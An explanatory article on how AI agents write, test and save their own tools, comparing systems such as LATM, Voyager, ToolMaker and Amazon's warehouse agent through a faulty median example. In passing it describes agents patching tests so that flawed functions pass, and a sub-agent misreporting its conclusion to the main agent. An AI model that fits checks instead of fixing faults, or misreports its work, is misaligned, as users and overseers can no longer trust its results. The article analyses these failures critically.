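# How AI agents write and test their own tools, and what can go wrong

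## What it means for an agent to write its own tools

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop that lets it take actions, such as searching the web, reading a file or running a program. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that each have a name, a description, inputs and an output. Programmers write most tools in advance, but some agents also write their own. When such an agent lacks a function it needs, it writes one (usually in Python), tests it, and keeps it for later tasks.

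Self-written tools are ordinary software and have the same kinds of bugs. The way they are checked is unusual, because the same language model often writes both the function and its test, and a pass is enough for the function to go into the store of saved tools. This raises the question of how much a passed test proves.

### Agents, tools and calls

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is conventional code that builds the model's prompt, reads its output, runs tools and feeds the results back, repeating these steps until the task is complete.

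A language model only produces text, so it never runs a tool directly. As *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) describes the process, the model writes structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The surrounding system parses that text, runs the tool and returns the result, which the model reads before deciding what to do next. Suppose a user wants an agent to send Alice's passport to the HR department. The model calls an employee search to get Alice's identifier, uses it to fetch the passport, looks up HR's address, and sends the email. The model has to run again between these four tool calls, which is slow and expensive.

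To make a call, the model has to know what the tool is for and what to put into it. Programmers write the second part down as a signature: the function's name, its inputs with their types, and the type of its result. Here is the signature of a function that finds the median, the middle value of a list of numbers:

`median(values: list[float]) -> float`

It takes one input called `values`, which is a list of decimal numbers, and it returns one decimal number. A schema holds the same information in a form that software can read and check. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents, defines a tool by its name and an input schema, with an optional description and an optional output schema. For the median tool that comes to something like this:

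```
{
  "name": "median",
  "description": "Return the median of a list of numbers.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "values": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "number"}}
    },
    "required": ["values"]
  },
  "outputSchema": {"type": "number"}
}
```

This definition does not include the function's code. An agent that chooses tools from such definitions sees only a name, a sentence and some types, so it cannot tell whether the function returns the median.

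### A tool that passes its test and is faulty

Say a user asks an agent for the typical delivery time in a table of orders, and the agent has no median function. It writes one:

```python
def median(values: list[float]) -> float:
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    ordered = sorted(values)
    n = len(ordered)
    return ordered[n // 2]
```

The function sorts the list, counts its elements, and returns the element at position `n // 2`, which is half the count, rounded down. Python numbers positions from zero, so in a list of three the function returns the second element, at position 1.

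Next the agent writes a unit test, a small program that calls the function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. (The Python documentation's *unittest* page similarly defines a test case as a check for a specific response to particular inputs.) The agent picks the list [3, 1, 2] as the input and 2 as the expected value. The function sorts the list into [1, 2, 3] and returns 2, so the test passes.

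The same function returns 3 for the list [1, 2, 3, 4], because half of four is two and position 2, counting from zero, holds the third element. The correct answer is 2.5, so the tool is faulty even though it passed its test.

The pass was some evidence that the function worked. If the agent had forgotten to sort the list, the function would have returned 1, the middle element of [3, 1, 2], and the test would have failed. But many wrong functions would also pass this test. The mean of 3, 1 and 2 is also 2, so a `median` function that actually computed the mean would pass, as would one that always returned 2.

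Knowing that 2.5 is the right answer requires a specification, meaning a statement, independent of the code, of what the function should do, including on unusual inputs. The Python documentation's *statistics* page supplies one. The median is the middle value when the count is odd and the average of the middle two when it is even. With no values, the function should raise a particular error. The same page also defines `median_high`, which returns the larger of the two middle values when the count is even. The agent's function computes the same result on any non-empty list of numbers, so it would give correct answers if it were called `median_high`. Reading the code alone therefore can't reveal the fault; someone has to compare the code with a statement of what the user wanted.

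The error is also systematic. Call the two middle values of an even-length list *a* and *b*, with *a* ≤ *b*. The median is (*a* + *b*)/2, but the function returns *b*, which is too high by (*b* − *a*)/2. The result is therefore correct for lists of odd length and for lists of even length whose middle values are equal, and too high for all others. For delivery times of 2, 3, 9 and 30 days, the function returns 9 instead of 6. The error is easy to miss because the function doesn't crash and 9 days is a plausible delivery time.

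Testing more inputs, such as the list [1, 2, 3, 4], would expose the fault if the test's expected value is 2.5. But a model that has confused the median with the upper middle value may well make the same mistake in the test and write 3. The faulty tool would then pass the second test too.

### Tests the model has not seen

An agent that sees a test fail can also keep patching its code until that test passes, even though the code may still be wrong for other inputs. Developers guard against this with held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it writes or repairs the tool.

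*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that diagnoses warehouse alarms, for instance when robotic stations stand idle because of a blockage further up the conveyor. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, and a language model wrote one tool for each. Every tool takes a warehouse, a time and some context, and returns a verdict of true, false or "no data" with supporting detail. The team used 8,011 labelled cases to write and repair the tools and held back another 8,022 to test them. A tool counted as a success only if it gave the right verdict on all its held-out cases.

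With the best of the four models the team compared, the procedure succeeded 94.5% of the time. Four decision points accounted for almost all the failures, and three of those failed in the same way as the median function. Their tools went wrong on unusual inputs, such as negative denominators and missing values, which neither the written procedure nor the training cases covered. No test exposed these errors during repair, so they were not fixed. These tools failed on one to three of roughly 200 cases, and the team judged that good enough to deploy the library, in which 42 of the 44 tools had passed everything.

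This set-up has an important advantage over the median example, because the tool-writing model did not help decide what counted as correct. The expected verdicts came from a labelling program whose logic human experts had specified. An agent that meets a new problem in the middle of a task usually has neither such a program nor a set of labelled cases.

### Throwaway scripts and saved tools

Agents have written code for years without keeping it. A coding agent that needs the median of one column can write five lines, run them, read the result and discard the code. If the code contains the `n // 2` fault, the user gets one wrong number. The next time, the model writes new code, which may be correct or wrong in a different way.

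An agent saves a tool in a library for use in later tasks, and any fault in the tool recurs whenever an input triggers it. If half the lists in those tasks have an even number of elements, up to half the medians will be too high, and the error will carry into every report and tool that relies on them. The agent doesn't get another chance to write the function correctly, because it saved the function to avoid writing it again.

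*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for agents in general. It defines a self-evolving agent as one that changes itself (its toolset, for example) based on its own experience in order to do better in future, with a lasting effect on how it acts. A saved function that the agent keeps using meets that last condition, but a script that disappears after one answer doesn't.

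Saving a tool permanently also makes it easier to fix, because one correction repairs all its later uses. Amazon's system logs the version, inputs and outputs of every call, and a second agent reviews the logs in batches. Changes in the data are easier to spot with a tool that always gives the same output for the same input than with freshly written code, which varies from run to run and can hide them. A person or a program still has to check the logs to notice these changes.

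Either kind of code also needs somewhere to run. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a guide for developers, warns that code written by agents requires a secure environment with sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, and counts this as a drawback of the approach. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the running code can reach. It limits the damage code can do to its surroundings, but it doesn't check whether the code's answers are right. The median function needs no files, networks or credentials, so even in a sandbox that denied it all three, it would still return 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of 2.5.

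### Why agents keep the tools they write

The simplest reason for an agent to write its own tools is that the right one may not exist. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* that teaching models to use tools only helps where suitable tools are available. No programmer can foresee every function a user's unusual spreadsheet will need.

Saved tools also reduce repeated work. In the passport example, the agent often looks up an employee and then fetches a document, so combining the two steps into a single tool saves one run of the model each time. In the Amazon example, a sub-agent used to write new database queries at every decision point, typically over 10 to 20 turns of the model. With saved tools, the median time to diagnose an alarm fell by 42%, and the agent's output per alarm fell from about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read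 and write) to about 6,200. Generating the whole library took about 800,000 tokens, once, so the tools would save that many tokens after roughly 90 alarms. The break-even point in money will differ, since a larger model builds the tools and a smaller one uses them, but the tools have by now served more than 5,000 alarms.

Finally, saved tools make results vary less. A model that writes new code for each request will sometimes write different code for the same request. Kujanpää and colleagues found that the sub-agent sometimes queried a similar but wrong metric, and sometimes reached the right conclusion but misreported it to the main agent. Saved tools removed both problems. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. The second drop, which the paper's summary reports as "up to 53%", is from about 25 wrong diagnoses to 12.

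However, a tool can be consistent and still be wrong, like the faulty median function. Amazon's tools made the agent more accurate, presumably because they had first been tested on thousands of cases with trustworthy answers. Tools that had passed only their author's own tests would reduce variation just as well, but they might consistently give the wrong answer.

### From research systems to everyday agents

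The idea took shape in 2023, when several research groups independently had language models write their own tools: Voyager, an agent that built up skills as programs while playing the video game Minecraft; CREATOR, which wrote a tool for each problem; and LATM, from Cai and colleagues, which made tools for reuse. *LLM With Tools* (Shen, 2024) described this as a move from tool user to tool creator, and noted that finding the right tool again in a growing collection was still an unsolved problem. Supporting infrastructure followed. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024 and, in October 2025, Agent Skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them. A month later, its guide to code execution suggested that agents save working code as reusable functions and build up a toolbox over time. By the summer of 2026, Amazon's tools were in production, and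 *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) had presented a model trained both to create and to use tools, so that it writes tools it can call reliably.

Personal agents now routinely write their own tools. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Nous Research's Hermes Agent creates new skills on its own after it has worked on a problem for a long time or fixed an error. A skill in Hermes is mainly a written procedure, though it can include helper scripts, and the agent can also rewrite and delete skills. The skill template in Nous Research's *Skills System* documentation ends with a "Verification" section, where the agent writes how to confirm that its own procedure worked. An owner can require human approval for every change, but this setting is off by default.

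## How a tool is made, step by step

LATM, which Cai and colleagues built in 2023, is a good example to follow from start to finish because it divides tool-making into small steps and they published the prompt for each one. It uses two language models. A strong, expensive model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) makes a tool once, and a cheaper one (GPT-3.5 Turbo) uses it on every later request of the same kind. At the time, a GPT-4 call cost more than 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 Turbo call, so splitting the work this way could save a lot of money.

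### Writing the function

One of LATM's six test tasks is scheduling. Each question lists the times when two people are free and asks for the earliest slot that fits a meeting of a given length. The strong model receives three of these questions with their correct answers, and an instruction to write a general Python function for this type of problem. If the code crashes, the system adds the error message to the conversation and the model tries again, up to three times.

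GPT-4's function for this task takes A's free times, B's free times and the meeting's length in minutes. It compares each of A's free periods with each of B's and returns the start of the first overlap that is long enough. The code contains nothing specific to the three questions, and writing code this general is the hard part. When Cai and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 Turbo as the tool maker on the harder tasks, it mostly failed because its functions weren't general enough and might work only on the examples it had seen.

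### Testing the function, but repairing the test

Next, the tool maker gets three more solved questions, which it did not have when it wrote the function. It writes a unit test for each. The test turns the question into inputs, calls the function, converts the result into the form of the answer (a letter, if the question is multiple choice) and compares it with the correct answer from the dataset. So the model writes the test but doesn't choose the expected value, unlike the agent in the median example, which made up both.

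If a test fails, the model receives the error and again has up to three retries. It may change only the test (the lines that turn the question into a function call and the result into an answer), not the function itself. A programmer would usually treat a failed test as a sign that the function is wrong, but these tests also have another purpose. Each passing test becomes an example that shows the cheaper model how to turn a question into a call. Cai and colleagues report that in their experiments this was the main use of the step.

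Suppose the tool maker has written the faulty median function, and one of the three new questions asks for the median of [1, 2, 3, 4]. The function returns 3 but the dataset's answer is 2.5, so the test fails. The model checks whether it copied the numbers correctly, rewrites the call and gets 3 again. After the last retry, the system abandons the tool without fixing the fault. If all three questions had used lists of odd length, the faulty function would have passed.

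A rewritten call can also make up for a flaw in the function. Say a function counts positions from zero while the questions count from one. The first test fails, so the model adds 1 to the result inside the test, and the test passes. The cheaper model will copy that correction from the example, so its answers will be right too. But the test has only shown that the function works with that correction. Another program that calls the function without it will be off by one.

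One advantage of the rule is that the model never rewrites the function in response to the second set of questions, so they remain a held-out test of it.

Three questions are very few, however. If a function answers a share *p* of all questions wrongly, and the test questions are a random sample, it passes all three tests with probability (1 − *p*)³. A function that is wrong 20% of the time passes about half the time, and one that is wrong half the time still passes one time in eight. Three passes therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 63%. Amazon's warehouse tools were each tested on about 180 held-out cases on average, and passing all of them would rule out error rates above about 1.6% with the same confidence.

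Even a large random sample tests a tool only on the kinds of question it contains. GPT-4's scheduling function got all 240 test questions right, but it returns the first overlap it finds, which is the earliest one only if both people's free times are listed in chronological order. If A's list has 14:00–15:00 before 9:00–10:00, and B is free from 9:00 to 15:00, the function offers 14:00 for a one-hour meeting instead of 9:00. The published sample question lists the times in order. If the others do too, no number of questions from that dataset would expose the problem, but a user who enters free times out of order could run into it.

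In practice, the step mostly filtered out faulty tools rather than helping the model fix them. Cai and colleagues ran 60 trials, five per task with each of two tool makers, and 40 trials produced a tool that passed. They saw the model correct a mistake with the help of error messages in only two trials.

### Passing the tool to a cheaper model

Once the tests pass, the system sends the tool maker a prompt that begins "Success! The function is correct", although three tests can't establish that. The prompt asks the tool maker to package the function with the three worked calls, and this package becomes part of the cheaper model's prompt. For each new question, the cheaper model writes a single call in the same style, and the system runs it.

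The table gives the results on all six tasks, with 240 test questions each. "Valid tools" is the number of trials, out of five, in which the tool maker produced a function that passed its tests. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers, and GPT-4 made every tool used in them.

| Task | Valid tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo as maker | Valid tools, GPT-4 as maker | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tool | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with tool | GPT-4, no tool | GPT-4, with tool |
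|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects from clues | 0 | 3 | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Tracking five shuffled objects | 0 | 4 | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Closing open brackets | 5 | 5 | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
| Sorting words | 5 | 5 | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0 | 3 | 18.9 | 100 | 55.6 | 100 |

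These models are old and the numbers are of historical interest, but the pattern is still instructive. The weaker model could make tools for the three easy tasks but none of the hard ones. It could, however, use a tool for a hard task once GPT-4 had made it. That is why later systems, including Amazon's, also build tools with a larger model than the one that uses them.

The remaining errors came at least partly from how the models called the functions. For the ordering task, GPT-4 wrote a function that tries every order of the five objects and returns the first that satisfies all the clues. The user model has to translate each clue into a line of code, and GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same function. In the bracket task, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo because it sometimes closed a few brackets itself while copying the input. The function then received a different problem,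 which no test of the function could have prevented.

### Deciding whether an existing tool fits

When different kinds of requests arrive in a stream, LATM uses a third model, the dispatcher, to match each request to a saved tool. The dispatcher reads a description of each tool and an example of the task it solves. If a tool fits, the dispatcher passes it to the cheaper model along with the request. If none fits, a strong model or a human answers the request, and the system collects such requests until it has enough to make a new tool.

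As dispatcher, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the right tool about 95% of the time in test sets of 100 mixed questions. In a separate test, where half the task types had no tool yet, it correctly identified whether a new one was needed about 96% of the time. But tasks such as sorting words and scheduling meetings are easy to tell apart. A library that held both `median` and `median_high` would be a harder test.

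The other path is more worrying because the solved examples may be wrong. In the experiments, they came from datasets with known answers. In a live stream, some would come from the strong model, and the tool maker would write and test its function against them. GPT-4 without a tool got 56% of the scheduling questions right, so if its errors were independent, six examples in a row would all be correct only about 3% of the time. It got none of the remainder problems right. A tool maker given those examples would either fail to find a function that fits them or, worse, find one that reproduces the wrong answers.

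### Other triggers, other tests

Several other systems follow similar steps but differ in what prompts the agent to make a tool, what counts as a pass and what they keep. In *CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT wrote a new tool for every problem it faced. The Minecraft agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) collected skills as it explored. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, which turns the code that scientists publish with their papers into tools. *From Atomic Actions to Standard Operating Procedures* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoSOP, which combines simple actions into larger tools.

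| System | What triggers a new tool | What counts as validation | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATM | A new kind of request, with solved examples | Three tests with known answers | The function and three sample calls |
| CREATOR | Every problem | The code runs without an error | Nothing, in the main experiments |
| Voyager | The next goal, which GPT-4 proposes | A second GPT-4 judges that the goal was reached | The program, indexed by a description |
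| ToolMaker | A user's request and a code repository | A model finds the output of one example run plausible | The function and the software environment it needs |
| EvoSOP | Sequences of actions in past runs | An evaluation step, followed by pruning | Compound tools |
| Amazon's system | Each decision point in a written procedure | 100 to 200 labelled cases | A versioned function |

#### Code that runs

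CREATOR uses two prompts for each problem. In the first, the model writes a general tool with documentation, for example one that solves any system of three equations. In the second, it writes the code that applies this tool to the numbers in the question. The system runs both together, and if there is an error, the model sees the message and revises the tool or the code that calls it. Qian and colleagues argue that the split helps because the model can think about the method without being distracted by the details. Using two prompts instead of one raised accuracy on competition maths problems only from 57.2% to 59.7%. On a new set of 2,000 unusual questions, one prompt did very slightly better when the model had no hints.

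The code often ran but gave the wrong answer, which matters more for judging this kind of check. On the unusual questions (again without hints), CREATOR produced a valid final answer 98.7% of the time, but only 63.8% of its answers were correct. Repairing errors raised accuracy by roughly a tenth of its original value, but the repair step starts only when something crashes, so the faulty median function would never have triggered it.

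CREATOR makes a new tool for each problem, but Qian and colleagues also tested whether reusing tools would help. They put together 100 sets of three questions that have different stories but need the same method, such as a profit calculation. When the model could apply a correct tool from one question to the other two, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.3%. It improved in 39 sets and fell in two. This is good evidence for keeping tools that are known to work, but an agent would first have to find out which tools work.

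#### A model as judge

Minecraft doesn't come with a list of solved questions, so Voyager uses GPT-4 to check its programs. GPT-4 first proposes a goal that suits the agent's current situation, such as making a stone shovel. It then writes a program for that goal, with the five most relevant saved skills in its prompt as building blocks. After the program runs, a second GPT-4 looks at the state of the game, such as what the agent is carrying, and decides whether the goal was reached. If not, it suggests changes. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another goal. If the second GPT-4 approves the program, Voyager saves it in the library under an embedding of its description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and it lets the agent find the program again from a similarly worded plan.

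When Wang and colleagues removed the judge, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of items, the largest loss from removing any single kind of feedback. This shows that the judge was useful, but it doesn't measure how often the judge was right. The judge had an advantage over a model that only reads code because it could check facts about the game, such as a shovel in the inventory, that neither model could make up. It still sometimes made mistakes, such as not recognising spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. When the judge rejects a success like this, the agent loses a good skill or some time. If it accepted a failure, a bad skill would enter the library, where later skills could build on it.

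Voyager also adds a skill to its library after the skill has worked in just one situation. A program that made a shovel when there was plenty of wood nearby may fail where there is none. Still, the library helped on average. In a new world, with an empty inventory, Voyager completed each of four unfamiliar tasks in all three attempts, taking an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task. Without the library, it took an average of 26 to 36 rounds and failed once.

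ToolMaker also relies on a model's judgement, and in this case the quality of that judgement can be checked. The user provides a task description, the address of a code repository, and a list of inputs with one example value for each. An agent first installs the repository and its dependencies. The system saves the result as a Docker image, a snapshot of a software environment that other machines can run. The model then explores the code, plans, and writes a Python function, which the system runs on the example. There is no expected output to compare with, so the model checks whether the output looks plausible for the task and whether there are signs of errors. If the result fails this check, the model diagnoses the problem and rewrites the function, starting each time from the clean environment.

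Wölflein and colleagues scored the finished tools on held-out tests. They prepared 15 tasks, mostly medical, with 42 further sets of inputs and 124 unit tests. A tool counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests. Using GPT-4o, ToolMaker got 12 of the 15 tools right, while OpenHands, a general software engineering agent, got three right with the same model. ToolMaker's tools passed 94% of the individual tests and cost an average of $0.94 each to make.

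ToolMaker's loop ends only when the model accepts the output, so the model had presumably judged the three failed tools successful too. One was supposed to predict which parts of a protein touch each other. It failed on an input with a mask token, a placeholder for an unknown part of the sequence, because the user's example hadn't contained one. When the researchers added a mask token to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. But they knew what to add only because a held-out test had failed. Someone using ToolMaker on their own repository has no such tests unless they write them.

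#### Many labelled cases, and repairs to the function

Amazon's system, from Kujanpää and colleagues, rewrites a function when it fails a test, which LATM's rule forbids. First, an agent works through three labelled cases against the live data. This shows the tool maker the real field names, data types and values, which the written procedure leaves out. The tool maker then writes a function, and the system runs it on all the training cases for that decision point. The same model, given a second prompt, writes a short diagnosis of the failures, and the tool maker uses it to rewrite the function. After at most three rounds, the system keeps the version that passed the most training cases.

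These repairs worked much better than LATM's, raising the success rate from 84.9% to 94.5%. The models were newer, but they also had far more information than three examples and an error message. At one of the four troublesome decision points, though, repair did harm. The written procedure didn't make clear what period to average a measurement over, and the rewrites made the function fit the training cases but follow the text less closely. In trials with a stronger model, extra cases for the unusual inputs raised the success rate to 96.6%. When the team also clarified the text, which repairing the function could not do, the rate reached 99.9%.

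#### Tools made of other tools

EvoSOP searches an agent's past runs for series of simple actions, such as reading and writing files, and turns each series into a single callable tool. It then merges and evaluates these tools, prunes the collection, and repeats the cycle. Ding and colleagues report that it had higher success rates and needed far fewer rounds of interaction than the systems they compared it to. A successful past run is a sensible starting point because the sequence has worked at least once, but it may have worked because of something particular to that run. A compound tool also inherits any fault in its parts.

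Pruning matters because agents make more tools than they need. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested agents with two recent models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on two benchmarks of office work. On one benchmark, Opus 4.8 created 21 tools and used 12 of them in later tasks, while GPT-5.5 created 12 and used six. Scores on tasks where the agents called their own tools showed no detectable gain over plain shell commands. Calls to saved tools succeeded about as often as fresh code with Opus 4.8, and less often with GPT-5.5. The benefit that LATM found in 2023 may have largely disappeared for strong models on varied tasks, but Amazon's agent, which repeats the same procedure thousands of times with a small model, still gains a lot.

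### The loop, and where faults enter

These systems run roughly the loop below, in which each letter marks a point where a fault can enter. Faults at A and H produce wrong answers even if the function is correct, so testing the function can't reveal them. Faults at B are the most troublesome for an agent that tests its own work, because it writes both the code and the tests from the same description of the task. If that description leaves out lists of even length, the function may mishandle them and the tests may never include one.

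```
handle(request):
    tool = find_in_library(request)          # A: the tool doesn't fit the request
    if there is no tool:
        task = describe_task(request)        # B: an unusual case is missing
        signature = choose_signature(task)   # C: an input or type is wrong
        code = write_function(signature)     # D: the logic is wrong
        tests = write_tests(task)            # E: too few inputs, or a wrong

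#    expected value
        while tests fail and retries remain:
            repair the code or the tests     # F: the repair fits the tests

#    but not the task
        if tests still fail:
            give up
        tool = save(signature, code)         # G: the description is misleading,

#    or a hidden fault persists
    call = write_call(tool, request)         # H: the inputs are wrong
    return run(call)                         # I: the code can reach more

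#    than it needs
```

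## Errors in the signature and in the code

An agent that writes a tool has to decide what the tool should accept and return, and then write code that does it. Suppose it gives the median tool this signature:

`median(values: list[int]) -> int`

Whatever code follows, the tool can't do what the user wanted. The median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2.5, and a function that returns a whole number has to round it. Delivery times of 1.5 and 2.25 days don't even fit the input type. (Python ignores these types when it runs a function, but software that checks calls against the schema will refuse such a list.)

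This is an interface error, meaning a mistake in the signature or its schema. The `n // 2` fault is an implementation error, because the signature is fine but the code returns the wrong element. Fixing an implementation error only requires rewriting the function body, but fixing an interface error means changing the signature, which can break every saved example and every other tool that calls the function the old way.

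A failed test doesn't show which kind of error caused it. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) makes a similar point about code generation in general, where a test can fail because the code is wrong or because the specification led the model to misread what the developer wanted. Most repair methods assume that the code is wrong.

A model that wrote a tool also has trouble noticing when the interface is unclear, because it already knows what the code does. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* addresses this by training one model both to write tools and to use them. In some rounds the model writes a function and a schema from four solved examples. In others it sees only a tool's schema and must use the tool to answer a question, so a vague interface lowers its score. It also gets a bonus when the names and inputs in its code match those in its schema.

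A model with 4 billion parameters scored 68.8% on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle when training rewarded only writing tools, and 78.3% with the full method. A model with 30 billion parameters did better with the smaller model's tools than with its own (76.6% against 70.2% across 25 tasks). Better code may explain part of that gain, but a larger model doesn't necessarily write more usable tools.

### Designing the interface from scratch

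Most tests of tool-making give the model a signature or judge only the final answer, so they can't tell the two kinds of error apart. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, built a benchmark that scores them separately. They start from this formula:

P(schema, code | request) = P(schema | request) × P(code | schema)

The chance that a model answers a request with a particular schema and particular code is the chance that it chooses that schema, times the chance that it then writes that code for it. If a model designs a suitable schema 80% of the time and writes correct code for 70% of those schemas, it produces a working tool 56% of the time.

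The last term should strictly be P(code | schema, request). By leaving out the request, the formula assumes that the schema contains everything about the request that the code needs. The median tool's schema doesn't mention lists of even length, so someone writing the code from the schema alone would have to already know what a median is.

Xia and colleagues collected 86 MCP servers, which are programs that each offer a group of tools, with 508 tools between them. A model receives a description of what a server should do, without any schema, and has to produce both the interfaces and the code. The benchmark has 9,441 unit tests and 2,150 tasks, and scores the result at four levels:

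1. Whether the server starts, stays responsive and returns a readable list of its tools.
2. Whether the names and inputs of the tools resemble those of the original server. Missing tools and superfluous ones both lower this score.
3. Whether the tools return the right output, on ordinary tests and on a stricter set that adds boundary cases and invalid inputs.
4. Whether the tools help an agent solve tasks, compared with the original tools. The same agent, running on Qwen3-14B, tries each task with both sets, and a language model grades the attempts.

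Each model worked under two conditions, either writing everything in one attempt or having up to 10 steps to run its code in a sandbox, look at what happened and revise. The models could not see the unit tests. The table shows results for four of the models, in per cent. The second-to-last column is the strict test score divided by the share of servers that ran, a rough calculation from the published figures.

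| Model | Servers that ran | Interface match | Ordinary tests | Strict tests | Strict tests, per server that ran | Help with tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1, one attempt | 75.9 | 68.8 | 28.1 | 16.1 | 21 | 37.2 |
| gpt-5.1, with repair | 94.1 | 86.7 | 42.1 | 24.6 | 26 | 60.4 |
| gemini-3-flash, one attempt | 14.0 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 26 | 10.3 |
| gemini-3-flash, with repair | 97.7 | 91.2 | 44.8 | 25.5 | 26 | 58.1 |
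| Qwen3-235B, one attempt | 33.3 | 32.0 | 14.3 | 10.8 | 32 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, with repair | 97.1 | 72.2 | 36.3 | 21.2 | 22 | 47.2 |
| gpt-4.1, one attempt | 73.8 | 67.5 | 26.1 | 12.9 | 17 | 33.0 |
| gpt-4.1, with repair | 75.6 | 69.1 | 28.8 | 14.5 | 19 | 43.3 |

(The paper's running text disagrees with its own results table in places. It gives 72.6% for gemini-3-flash on the strict tests after repair, for example, where the table has 25.5%.)

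Repair helped every model here. It raised the share of gemini-3-flash's servers that ran from about one in seven to nearly all. Its strict test score per running server was 26% both before and after repair, so the whole improvement on those tests could have come from more servers starting. However, the servers that ran at the first attempt were probably easier, and keeping the same score on harder ones would take some real improvement. gpt-5.1's score per running server rose from 21% to 26%. With gpt-4.1, repair got hardly any more servers to run, and test scores hardly changed.

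The interface match never exceeds the share of servers that ran, presumably because a server that doesn't start has no tools to compare. After repair, the interface match for gpt-5.1 and gemini-3-flash is over 90% of that share. This suggests that these models mostly designed the right interfaces and got the code wrong, but that conclusion depends on the benchmark's test scoring, which has problems.

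### Why running the code fixes crashes

When a program crashes, Python prints the type of error and the line where it stopped, which is often enough to fix the problem. Python shows no error when a program runs normally but returns a wrong answer. An agent that runs the faulty median function on [1, 2, 3, 4] sees a 3, and will notice the mistake only if it already knows that the answer should be 2.5.

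*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) divides program runs this way, into execution failures and "silent successes". If a program executes but differs from what the user asked for, the run doesn't show the difference.

More detailed feedback is of limited help. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) is about traces, which record the values a program computes as it runs. A trace of the median function would show the sorted list [1, 2, 3, 4], a count of 4, the position 2 and the result 3. Every step follows the code as written, so the trace is useful only to a model that can determine what should have happened instead.

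Fixing a crash can also expose a wrong answer hidden by the crash. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), which tests translation between programming languages, found that the model Codestral could fix many Go compiler errors about unused imports and variables, but some of the programs still had logical errors. The same may have happened with many of gemini-3-flash's servers.

Models have more trouble fixing wrong answers than name or syntax errors, even when a reliable test points them out. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to five attempts at each of 164 short Python problems and showed them the error message from the problem's own tests after every failure. The models eventually fixed about 77% of name errors (uses of a variable or function that doesn't exist) and 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of wrong answers from code that ran. On a second set of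 257 shorter problems, they fixed about 63% of the wrong answers.

Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds of repair. Some attempts returned to earlier errors. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick gave a wrong answer, then used an undefined name, then gave a wrong answer twice more, and then wrote a program that didn't finish in time. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found the same order of difficulty with four models and two programming languages. It also found that reasoning models kept improving from round to round, while the others levelled off early.

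An agent can also discard the code and start again. Arimbur compared repair with five independent attempts on four of the models. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest, solved more problems by starting again (79.9% against 76.8%). Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair (93.3% against 90.9%), which used less than half as many tokens as starting again. So error messages seem to help a stronger model more, although the two methods also used different randomness settings.

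All of these models at least learned that their answer was wrong. The models in Xia and colleagues' benchmark could run their code but had no expected values to compare the output with, unless they made some up. Amazon's repair loop had expected values in its labelled cases, so it could correct wrong verdicts that running the code alone would never have revealed.

### How far to trust the scores

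According to the appendix of *Tool-Genesis*, the paper's test scores are averages of how similar a tool's output is to the expected output, although the main text describes them as the share of tests that the tool passes. For structured output, half of each score depends on whether the field names match, and the other half on whether the two outputs have similar embeddings.

Suppose the expected output is `{"median": 2.5}` and the faulty function returns `{"median": 3}`. Its field name matches, so it gets full marks for the first half of the score and some for the second, which puts it above 50%. A correct function that returns `{"result": 2.5}` gets nothing for the first half, so it can't score more than 50% and ranks below the faulty one. A score of 25.5% therefore doesn't mean that 25.5% of the answers were correct, and the true share could be higher or lower.

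A good tool with a different interface can also score badly. One of the collected servers has an Airbnb search tool with 12 inputs, including separate ones for adults, children, infants and pets. Another programmer might reasonably have used a single input for the number of guests. Each unit test consists of a tool's name, its inputs and an expected output, all taken from the original server, so a test that supplies `adults` and `children` would presumably fail on the second tool.

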